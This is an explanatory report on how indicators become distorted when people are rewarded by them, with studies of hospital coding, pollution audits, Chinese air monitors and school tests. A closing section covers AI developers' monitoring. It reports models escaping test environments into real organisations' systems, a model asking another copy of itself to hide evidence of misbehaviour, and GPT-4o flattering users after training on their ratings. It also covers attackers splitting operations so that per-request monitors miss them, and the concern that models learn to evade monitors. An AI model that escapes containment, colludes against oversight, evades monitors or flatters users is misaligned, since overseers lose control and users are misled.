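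To be fair to hospitals with sicker patients, Medicare adjusts the rates for risk. In simplified form,

adjusted rate = average rate × (actual readmissions / predicted readmissions)

where the prediction comes from each patient's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 200 return and 200 were expected to, with an average rate of 20%. The adjusted rate is 20%. If doctors record more diagnoses for the same patients, the prediction might rise to 220. The same 200 still return, but the adjusted rate is now 18.2%, and the hospital seems to have improved.

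*Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) reports a national increase in the number of diagnoses listed for each hospital admission. Until the end of 2010, the electronic claim form had room for nine or ten diagnoses. From January 2011, Medicare encouraged hospitals to use a new version with room for 25. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. Two months later only 15% did, and 70% listed eleven or more.

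The researchers calculated the adjusted rates twice, once with every diagnosis and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two series were practically identical until December 2010 and then diverged. After the law passed, the fall in readmissions sped up by 1.04 percentage points a year with all the diagnoses, but by 0.54 points, or 48% less, with nine. Over the 30 months before penalties began, this amounts to an extra fall of 2.6 points with all the diagnoses and 1.35 with nine.

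Hospitals did have a motive to exaggerate their patients' illnesses, but the new claim format seems to explain the increase in recorded diagnoses better. Most of the increase came within a few weeks of the format change, not when the law passed or the penalties began. The share of admissions with eight or fewer diagnoses hardly changed, although a hospital trying to make its patients look sicker would have had reason to add diagnoses to those claims too. The change was in claims that had previously run out of space. The programme also took most of its diagnoses from claims made in the year before the admission, which are harder to manipulate in advance.

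Ody and colleagues found that hospitals listed the diagnoses that most affect predicted risk near the front, both before and after the change. If hospitals had started listing the most serious diagnoses last, cutting the claims back to nine diagnoses would not work.

The researchers then re-examined the other main evidence for the programme, that readmissions fell more for the patients it covered than for others. The covered patients had higher readmission rates to begin with. If one group starts at 20% and another at 15%, and both rates fall by a tenth, the first falls by 2 points and the second by 1.5. Comparing the falls in points wrongly attributes the extra half point to the programme. After allowing for this problem and the earlier one, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the fall among covered patients from the falls in the comparison groups. They conclude that the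 programme either did nothing or led all hospitals to improve, by about half as much as earlier studies had claimed. The data cannot show which, because hospitals may have applied what they learned from the covered patients to everyone else.

The longer form affected other indicators too. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that risk-adjusted death rates fell between 2010 and 2017 for all the conditions it examined. It attributes the fall partly to changes in coding and partly to real improvement.

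### Diagnoses that raise payments

The readmissions programme gave hospitals only a weak and indirect reason to record more diagnoses. Private Medicare Advantage plans, which now cover more than half of Medicare's members, have a direct financial reason, because the government pays them more for members whose recorded diagnoses predict higher costs. Plans therefore look hard for diagnoses, for example by sending nurses to members' homes and reviewing old charts.

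Private Medicare plans can distort the figures without giving any member a false diagnosis. Suppose two equally ill groups of 1,000 people each include 300 diabetics. Doctors in traditional Medicare, who mostly earn nothing extra by recording the disease, record it for 200 of their group, while the private plan records it for all 300. An auditor who checks the plan's records against its members' blood tests will find no errors. But because the government bases its payments on the costs and coding of traditional Medicare, it will pay the plan as though its members were sicker than the other group.

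Analysts estimate how much private Medicare plans inflate their members' risk scores by comparing them with the scores of similar people in traditional Medicare. In March 2025 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission projected that more intensive coding would add about $40 billion to 2025 payments to the plans, even after the government had reduced every plan's scores by 5.9% to allow for the problem. If some plans search for diagnoses much harder than others, a uniform reduction takes too little from those plans and penalises plans that code the way traditional Medicare does. Frankel and Kartik's model predicts this difficulty when people differ in gaming ability.

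The $40 billion is an estimate of excess payment. Only a review of medical records can show how much of it reflects diagnoses that patients do not have.

### Comparing records with surveys

When there is no threshold or new form around which to look for distortion, an analyst can compare the records with an independent measure. English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients said they had in a survey that year, cited by Bevan and Hood.

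The 19-point gap could arise without hospitals lying, because patients may misremember or start counting earlier than the hospital does. Some hospitals kept people waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Patients would naturally include that wait, which the hospital left out. The last-digit test would not detect this practice, because the times staff recorded were correct from the moment they let the patient in. Two years earlier only 69% of patients had reported a stay under four hours, so by patients' own account the service had improved, though their figure was still well below the official one.

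A gap between official figures and patients' survey answers is better evidence of distortion if it opens after the stakes change than if it is seen at only one point in time, because patients' memories are unlikely to get worse in the year a government introduces a target. Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, used this reasoning to compare official statistics with household surveys in several African countries.

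Where governments abolished primary school fees and began to pay schools a grant for each pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates. After Kenya made this change in 2003, its education ministry recorded a large rise in enrolment, while surveys that asked families whether their children went to school showed little change. The grant gave head teachers a reason to keep absent children on the roll. A more innocent explanation is that schools had previously left out pupils whose families could not pay, and that the new records corrected the omission. In that case, the official figures should have risen to the survey estimates and stopped there, rather than diverging from them.

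From 2000 an international fund paid poor countries for each additional child who received a full course of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, relying on the countries' own figures. Official coverage then rose faster than coverage measured by surveys. But official coverage can also be too high because health ministries divide the number of doses by an estimate of the number of infants, which may be too low if the last census is old. If 90,000 of 120,000 infants are vaccinated, coverage is 75%, but a ministry that believes there are only 100,000 infants will report 90%. Comparison with an unrewarded vaccine, such as the one for measles, helps distinguish the two explanations, because a low population estimate inflates coverage for both vaccines, while payment gives officials a reason to inflate only the rewarded one.

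Sandefur and Glassman conclude that governments misreported vaccinations to foreign donors, while schools misled their own governments about enrolment. A minister who relies on inflated enrolment figures might build classrooms that are not needed.

Surveys have errors too. Parents may say that a child attends school because they think they ought to, or forget which injections the child had. Errors that stay roughly constant cancel out of a comparison over time, but a change in the survey's questions could produce a false gap, just as the longer claim form produced a false improvement.

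### Distortion that leaves no trace

Some distortions change the records without producing a spike or a break. In 2006 an audit found that six of the 31 English ambulance services had not recorded response times accurately, and that some of the six did not start the clock as soon as the call came in. In the invented service with 150 displaced calls, starting every clock 30 seconds late would put roughly 460 more calls within the target, about three times the number displaced. The distribution would shift left without changing shape, so the bunching method would not detect the change.

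The design of a target can also remove the statistical trace of manipulation. England later replaced the eight-minute standard with an average response time of seven minutes, measured to the arrival of the right vehicle, as Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes. Cutting a response from 12 minutes to 11 now helps as much as cutting one from 8 to 7. This is fairer to patients in remote villages, because under the old rule reaching them sooner did nothing for the target once eight minutes had passed. But staff who wanted to understate response times could now take a little off every call without creating an unusual cluster at any particular minute.

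Comparisons between organisations cannot reveal a distortion that is the same in all of them. If every hospital starts the clock ten minutes late, none stands out, and nobody can calculate the error from the hospitals' own data. The African comparisons have an outside measure, but researchers who looked only at changes in the gap between that measure and reported enrolment would still miss a school system that had always overstated enrolment by the same proportion.

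None of these methods detects effort being diverted away from work that nobody counts. Bevan and Hood report that one major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The waiting times for new patients were accurate, and incident forms revealed the harm.

Distortion is also hard to find when it has been present since records began. Ody and his co-authors could separate the effect of the longer form because they had four years of claims from before its introduction. England has no systematic record of emergency waits from before the four-hour target, so Gruber and his co-authors had to infer what the distribution would have been without the target from the shape of the existing one. If the target had altered all the waits, including the short ones, their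 curve would have been wrong throughout but might still have fitted the data well. The surest way to learn what records would look like without a target is to keep some places free of it, ideally chosen at random before data collection begins.

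## Experiments that changed who records and who is rewarded

An experimenter can change who makes the records, or who gains from them, in some places and leave the rest alone.

### Auditors who depend on the plant

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants that could pollute heavily must hire a private firm to audit them every year. The auditors visit in three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files false reports, but the plant chooses the auditor and pays the fee. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At such low fees, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

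The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment from 2009 with 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees;
- staff from independent engineering colleges turned up unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings;
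- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeats (52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half, 35,000 for the least accurate quarter).

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no reason to expect a second reading. The auditors had reported soot and dust from boiler chimneys at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for 73% of these plants, and above the limit for 7%. In the repeat readings, 19% of the plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit and 59% were above it.

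The repeat readings did not bunch in this way, which rules out two innocent explanations for the bunching in the auditors' reports: that plants were saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, or that the regulator had set a limit most plants already met. Either would have made the repeat readings bunch too. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the repeats.

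The new rules cut these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some remained, as auditors still reported 39% of soot readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms signing up for the experiment.

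Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and her co-authors explain that plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from honest audits because the regulator rarely punished them harshly. It used its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's power, in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than 50% over the limit.

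The size of the fall depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the fall, to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue that these extreme readings are genuine because the same plants also had high readings at other times.

Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year. Among those that filed, the fall in pollution was smaller and could have been due to chance. This suggests that, under the old rules, especially dirty plants had not filed. Anyone who judged the reform from the filed reports alone would have missed much of its effect. The survey avoided this problem by covering plants whether or not they had filed.

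The new rules came as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues offer some evidence from outside the random comparison. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just when pay for accuracy began. Under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after the colleges had checked one of their plants. Both results suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, but some parts of the package may do little on their own. For example, an auditor whose work nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

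### Air readings that bypass city officials

Chinese city officials faced a similar conflict of interest, since their promotion depended partly on air quality and their own bureaux collected the data. From late 2012 the central government required cities' monitoring stations to send it readings in real time. It set deadlines for successive waves of cities, starting with heavily polluted ones, and cities could switch early, so the rollout was not a randomised trial.

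*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities shortly before and after each city's switch. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre and stayed higher. The researchers call this a 35% increase, using the average after the switch, 99.5 micrograms, as the base. The rise was more than half of the level officials had been reporting before the switch.

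Satellite measurements of how much sunlight particles block showed no jump on the same dates. They are a rough check, because they cover the whole depth of the atmosphere and the comparison used monthly figures. But a real rise in pollution would also have had to begin in each city on whatever day that city switched.

The instruments for PM10 stayed the same, but the minimum for recording a daily average rose from 12 hours of readings to 20. Filling in the missing hours would have raised the average if officials had been dropping the smoggiest ones, but not if the hours had been missing at random. The jump in reported PM10 may therefore reflect omitted readings as well as lowered ones, and both are forms of misrecording.

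Greenstone and colleagues estimated under-reporting separately for 74 cities and found clear signs of it in 33, 12 of which hid more than 75 micrograms. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Under-reporting that varies this much between cities distorts their rankings as well as their reported levels, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Online searches for face masks and air filters rose sharply after the switch and remained higher, which suggests that residents had been protecting themselves too little. The government was also publicising air pollution more at the time, so better data may not explain all of the increase.

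### Hiring the monitor

Real-time reporting did not stop officials from interfering with the air around a sensor. Some sprayed water near the stations, and in Xi'an officials were caught stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and handed them to six private firms that it chose and paid. The reform resembles the first two parts of the Gujarat package on a national scale, although the government assigned the firms by tender rather than at random.

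Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities had a way round the reform. The six firms running the stations also sold equipment and services to city governments. After the reform, the chance that a city had given a contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the improvement the reform had brought.

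Cities chose when to sign their contracts, so this evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. The researchers also found that officials took less action over air pollution against factories within 15 kilometres of a station. This is consistent with collusion, since a city colluding with its monitor has less need to police its factories. A real clean-up of those factories could also explain it, if the satellite data were too imprecise to detect the improvement. But the clean-up would have had to begin around the time the city signed its contract, and the link to promotion would still need explaining.

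### School tests with little at stake

A bad reading could shut a factory in Gujarat or hold back a career in China. School tests in two Indian states suggest that records can be just as unreliable when much less depends on them.

Madhya Pradesh has tested over 6 million pupils a year since 2011. The government's policy institute praised the programme as best practice, according to ThePrint. A few weeks after one round, researchers retested a sample of the pupils on some of the same questions. Singh and Berg (2024), in *Myths of Official Measurement*, report that achievement in the official data was double that in the independent test.

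Pupils may have forgotten some answers by then or tried less hard for strangers, but neither is likely to halve a score. Within the same school, the gap was also smaller in grades where the official test came in several versions and outsiders marked it. Forgetting should not depend on who marks the test, though pupils in different grades may differ in other ways.

The inflation was worst for weak pupils. Singh (2020) also reports this in *Myths of Official Measurement*, an earlier paper with the same main title. Suppose one pupil can answer 20% of the questions and another 80%, but their official scores are 60% and 90%. The official gap is half the real one, and a head teacher choosing pupils for extra lessons might well pass over the one who needs them.

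Singh then ran an experiment in over 2,400 schools in Andhra Pradesh, published as *Improving Administrative Data at Scale* (2024), that compared tests on paper with tests on digital tablets. When teachers supervised paper tests, the results severely exaggerated what pupils knew, in both private and government schools. Singh found no evidence of such distortion in the tablet tests. Tablets may help by leaving no answer sheet for a teacher to correct afterwards, or by making it harder for pupils to copy from each other. Because it compared two complete ways of running a test, the experiment cannot show which of these matters.

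Singh concludes that ordinary school tests may be compromised "even without high-powered incentives". He also compared results on either side of several score thresholds in Madhya Pradesh. He found little evidence that the scores had changed anything through accountability, according to the abstract of the University of Lausanne talk *Myths of Official Measurement*. Fear of formal sanctions therefore cannot be the only reason for false scores, and abolishing sanctions would not by itself make the scores reliable.

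Even low-stakes tests carry some stakes. The policy website Ideas for India suggests that pupils and parents care about individual results, while teachers and officials care about the averages for their school or district. A teacher who supervises her own class may also help a struggling child out of kindness. This fits Ridgway's view of purely informational measures better than it fits the multitask model. But Singh did not vary the stakes, so his results do not show how much more distorted the scores would have been if teachers' pay had depended on them.

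### Prizes for Kenyan teachers

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied an experiment in western Kenya that varied the reward. A Dutch charity chose 50 of 100 primary schools at random and offered their teachers prizes. In 1998 and 1999, teachers could win items such as a suit or a tea set, worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary, if their school scored well or improved its scores on the district's exams. Teachers from other schools usually supervised these exams.

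To discourage schools from keeping weak pupils away from the exam, the charity gave every absent pupil 15 marks out of 100 in most subjects, less than a pupil could expect from guessing, and zero in English. It also set a separate exam of its own, which did not affect the prizes.

| Outcome in the second year | Prize schools compared with the others | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.22 standard deviations | Yes |
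| Pupils taking the district exams | +7.0 percentage points | Yes |
| Scores on the district exams | +0.14 standard deviations | Borderline |
| Scores on the charity's exam | −0.02 standard deviations | No |
| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 percentage points | No |
| Teachers present at school | +0.2 percentage points | No |
| Test-preparation sessions | +7.4 percentage points | Yes |

About two-thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to take the exams. An absent pupil counted for about 13 marks, averaged over seven subjects, while those who took the exams averaged 38. Each extra pupil who took them added about 25 marks to the school's total. Seven more exam-takers per hundred pupils raised the average by almost 1.8 marks, or 0.14 standard deviations, without any pupil learning more. The charity had hoped the rule would reduce dropping out, but it only got more of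 the enrolled pupils to take the exams.

The rest of the gain came from higher marks, and some of that was probably due to exam technique. The district exams were mostly multiple choice, while the charity's exam that year mostly used fill-in-the-blank questions. On the harder questions in the charity's English exam, pupils at prize schools improved more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank ones. Teachers who run preparation sessions tell pupils to answer every multiple-choice question, which raises marks even for those who don't know the answer.

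The evidence that pupils learned nothing more is weaker than it may appear from the table. The estimate for the charity's exam is compatible with effects from a loss of 0.14 standard deviations to a gain of 0.11, and the difference between this estimate and the one for the district exams could be due to chance. However, the gain on the prize formula disappeared the year after the prizes ended.

Results like these, which people often cite as examples of effort diversion, fit that description only in part. Teachers put more effort into what the prizes counted, but Glewwe and colleagues found no matching drop in attendance, homework or the quality of lessons. The multitask model would predict such a drop if coaching took time away from teaching. Teachers in the comparison schools were absent about a fifth of the time, so those at the prize schools may have had time to spare.

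There was little misrecording either. The researchers found one school where teachers had colluded with the exam supervisors to help pupils cheat, and the charity disqualified it for that year. Elsewhere they found little sign of the runs of identical correct answers that cheating tends to leave. Teachers were less accurate when they described their own work. Three-quarters of those interviewed said the prizes had led them to set more homework, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at the other schools.

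### Comparing the studies

| Setting | What changed | Independent measure | Evidence of distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Who chose, paid and checked the auditor | Repeat readings | Misrecording, which fell sharply |
| China, real-time reporting | How readings reached the government | Satellites | Misrecording, which fell sharply |
| China, private operators | Who ran the stations | Satellites | Probable misrecording through collusion |
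| Andhra Pradesh | Paper tests or tablets | Independent tests | Misrecording on paper only |
| Kenya | Teachers' rewards | An exam without prizes | Effort moved towards the exams, with no measured loss elsewhere |

Only the Gujarat experiment shows that changing the recorder also improved the conditions being recorded. The first Chinese study wasn't designed to test this. Its comparison depends on the air staying the same on the day of the switch, so it excludes any later clean-up.

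None of the studies varied both the stakes and who recorded the results. In Kenya the stakes changed, but outsiders supervised the exams, so teachers had little room to falsify results. In Andhra Pradesh the method of testing changed, but the stakes stayed low. A trial could vary both by offering prizes at half the schools and having outsiders supervise and mark the tests at half the schools with prizes and half of those without. It would show how much prizes distort the records when teachers supervise their own pupils, and how much of that distortion outside supervision prevents.

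Effects this large will not carry over to places that started with better records. Before the Gujarat study, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. An 80% cut in false passes amounted to 23 percentage points there, but it would amount to less than two where only 2% of readings are false. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. If it had ignored the auditors' reports, even accurate reports would have given plants little reason to clean up.

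Similar schemes can have different effects in different places. Glewwe and his co-authors compare their results with a randomised trial in India that also paid teachers for higher test scores. As in Kenya, attendance did not improve and preparation sessions became more common. But pupils in India also did better on unfamiliar kinds of question and in subjects that earned no reward. Glewwe and his co-authors could not tell whether the difference was due to the country, the tests or the design of the rewards.

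The randomised trials in Gujarat and Kenya each lasted two years, which may be too short to show what people eventually learn to do. In Kenya, the gain measured by the prize formula grew from 0.13 standard deviations in the first year to 0.22 in the second. Some teachers did not fully realise until the first prize-giving that absent pupils counted against them.

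## Monitoring data at AI developers: uses and documented cases

A company that runs an AI model for the public collects records on a scale that few hospitals or police forces could match. Its software automatically sends back data, called *telemetry*, about how people use the model and how the model behaves. Because the entries are automatic, a clerk can't leave one out to spare a manager a bad figure. But engineers choose in advance what the software logs, and staff or other software must interpret the logs to produce an indicator.

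### What developers record

The simplest records concern usage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied its coding tool using data from about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also sorts sessions by purpose (work, education or personal), how much autonomy users gave Claude, and success. Raw logs don't include these attributes, so a person or another model has to infer them from the conversation.

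Developers also record users' ratings and the model's refusals to do what a user asks. Automatic monitors put a *flag* on sessions or actions that may need review. If staff decide that something went wrong, they open an incident ticket and grade its severity. Each record is ambiguous in much the same way as the French police's alcohol tests:

| Record | Who or what makes it | Two possible reasons for a rise |
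|---|---|---|
| Session | Software | The model is more useful, or people need more attempts to get an answer |
| Thumbs-up | User | Answers are better, or more flattering |
| Refusal | The model | More people ask for harmful things, or the model is more cautious |
| Flag | A monitor | Behaviour is worse, or the monitor is more sensitive |
| Incident ticket | Staff | More goes wrong, or staff report more of it |
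| High severity grade | Staff | Incidents are worse, or the grader is stricter |

Recording rules matter as much for AI monitoring data as they do for crime statistics. MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) describes the AI Observatory, an independent project that has gathered 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 people who agreed to share them. The project found that the filter Anthropic uses to select work-related conversations would remove 48% of this material, and that a disproportionate share of what it removed was personal or sensitive. Someone who saw only the filtered figures could easily underestimate how often people discuss private troubles with a chatbot.

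### From a flagged session to a published figure

Anthropic's engineers and researchers use many *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports how the company monitors them. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before the agent takes it. That month it analysed over a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second monitor checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automatic review, which passes about 50 of them to people.

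Imagine that staff ask one of these agents to speed up a set of software tests, and that it deletes a slow test they had told it to keep. The case reaches a published figure only after a series of decisions:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| What to log, and how long to keep it | Engineers, in advance |
| Whether to block the deletion | Online monitor, using a threshold that people set |
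| Whether to flag the finished transcript | Second monitor, using another such threshold |
| Whether the case is among the most urgent of the week | Automatic review |
| Whether the agent disobeyed or misunderstood | Human reviewer |
| Whether this is an incident, and how severe | Human reviewer, using a grading scale |
| Whether to count transcripts, agents or incidents | Analysts |
| Whether to publish the count | Managers |

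The monitoring steps follow Mint's account. The other steps are assumptions, but any published count of incidents would need something like them.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second monitor flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Since it flags about 100,000 a week, it must read between 50 and 100 million. People read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, or 50 a week. If the automatic review wrongly dismissed 0.1% of the other 99,950, it would miss about 100 serious cases a week, twice the number of transcripts people read.

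A steady 50 cases a week would also be hard to interpret. If the number depends on how many transcripts reviewers have time to read, it will stay at 50 whether there are 60 serious cases or 600.

### Who uses the figures

Engineers use telemetry to find faults, and they tend to notice when it is wrong because the fault remains after the repair. Managers use it to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company tests a new ChatGPT model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the model.

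Training teams also use the ratings to change the model itself. The complaints desk has no equivalent, though a manager can use its log to put pressure on staff. Some developers also train on conversations. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that Anthropic mentions using data from people who opted in, but finds it unclear which products this covers.

Regulators mainly see incidents that companies have already classified as serious. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice gives them two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

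California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with a European maximum of €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

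A company can break either law by failing to report an incident. That should encourage companies to report doubtful cases, much as inspections encouraged English police to record too many crimes. But a report can lead to an investigation and bad publicity, and the words "serious" and "materially" are open to interpretation. The deadlines also start when the company learns of an incident, so a company that reads fewer transcripts will have fewer incidents to report. The European duty to keep track of incidents limits how much a company could avoid learning about them. These incentives are inferences from the wording of the laws, not findings about what any company has done.

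### Staff who classify events and set thresholds

Suppose a manager tells a safety team to halve the number of serious incidents. The team can make the agents safer, but it can also grade borderline cases as minor or raise the score at which the monitor flags a transcript. If 100,000 transcripts a week score above 80 and 60,000 score above 85, raising the threshold from 80 to 85 immediately cuts flags by 40%, and nobody has to falsify a record. An engineer might make the same change for a good reason, such as too many false alarms to handle.

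The claim that staff at AI developers would misrecord data under pressure is inferred from cases in police stations and hospitals. None of the AI cases described here includes evidence that anyone misrecorded a safety flag or an incident because of what depended on the record.

Since November 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers have classified their own misuse flags. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi) describes a system that looks for signs of misuse across many requests and opens a case when it finds them. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back. Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but cannot read the conversations.

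The arrangement protects customers' secrets. A customer's security team has strong reason to report an intruder, but less reason to report misuse if the culprit is a colleague or the company fears losing access to Claude. The customer supplies the auditors, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs, and Anthropic could not check a random sample of their verdicts without the customer's help. The system is probably too new to have produced evidence on whether any customer will report misuse as a false alarm.

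### Users who adapt

Abdullahi explains that attackers can evade a model's monitors by spreading an operation over several requests, each of which looks harmless when a filter examines it alone. In one operation against roughly 50 organisations, the attackers divided the tasks among several agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If a monitor judges requests one at a time, an attack that would be flagged as a single request may produce no flags when split into 20. The number of flags then falls while the number of attacks stays the same.

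Honest users probably adapt as well. A novelist whose request for a poisoning scene is refused may learn to say at the start that she is writing fiction. If many users learn this, the refusal rate falls even though neither the model nor what they want from it has changed, and an engineer might wrongly credit the latest update.

### Review that follows earlier discoveries

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review its old test transcripts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

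The transcripts had existed all along, but on a chart of incidents by date of discovery, the search would have produced a sudden rise in July.

Here extra attention made the record more complete, so the search itself was not a distortion. Distortion arises when someone compares areas that have had different amounts of attention. If reviewers read ten times as many transcripts about cybersecurity as about finance, they will probably find more incidents in cybersecurity, and those incidents can justify reading still more of its transcripts. This is the urn model with transcripts in place of streets, and the cycle will continue unless someone also reads a random sample of unflagged sessions. The transcripts that Anthropic re-read came from tests, so extending this pattern to customers' sessions is an inference, though a safe one wherever people can read only a small fraction of them.

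### Training on user ratings: GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The company had trained the update partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

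An invented example shows how ratings can rise while answers get worse. Suppose all ratings are genuine, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones. If a tenth of answers are flattering, the approval rate is 61%. If training raises that share to half, approval rises to 65%, and a manager sees an improvement of four points.

OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured flattery. The company relied on the users' response and released the version, which it has since called the wrong decision.

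The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded. If users prefer flattery, a model trained to please them will do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The testers' unease was closer to an independent measure, since the model had not been trained to satisfy the testers. OpenAI now says it will block a release on such evidence even when user trials look good.

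This is the clearest documented case of telemetry misleading an AI developer after the developer trained a model on it. But OpenAI wrote the account itself, within days, and called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Separating the causes would require training otherwise identical models with and without the ratings.

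Safety records could become distorted in a similar way if developers trained models until monitoring stopped flagging them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised this concern after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI's monitoring of its own use of the model had found incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the detection of these incidents reassuring, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably notice worse. It also approved of OpenAI not training against the model's written reasoning, which would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

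METR added that it might worry more if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitors. A fall in flags could therefore mean that models are behaving better or that they are hiding their misbehavior, which would be much worse. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which from tests before release, because telling the two apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

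### A target for pull requests

Software engineers propose changes to a company's code through *pull requests*, which colleagues normally review before merging. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the result using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. The company uses AI tools and puts AI features in its products but is not a leading AI developer, though AI developers keep the same kind of records.

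The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they took up AI, and with other developers at the company in the same month. They estimated that AI use had multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46. The rest of the rise occurred across the company at the same time, and the researchers could not determine how much of it came from the target, better models or something else.

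Even the figure of 1.46 is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare each new user only with people who had not yet started gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. These methods underestimate a benefit that grows with practice, according to He and colleagues.

The easiest way to meet such a target would be to split each change into two. He and colleagues found the opposite:

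- The median request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points.
- Requests that added features or fixed bugs rose faster than requests overall.
- Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.
- The change at the date of the announcement was small, whereas staff who were padding their figures would probably have started straight away.

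These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the company got more done. Lines of code are a poor measure of work when software writes them, and a rise in bug fixes could mean that engineers were fixing old bugs or introducing new ones. A developer might also have started submitting more trivial changes in the same month as taking up AI, though colleagues who never used AI faced the same target. None of the checks measures what the added code accomplishes, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

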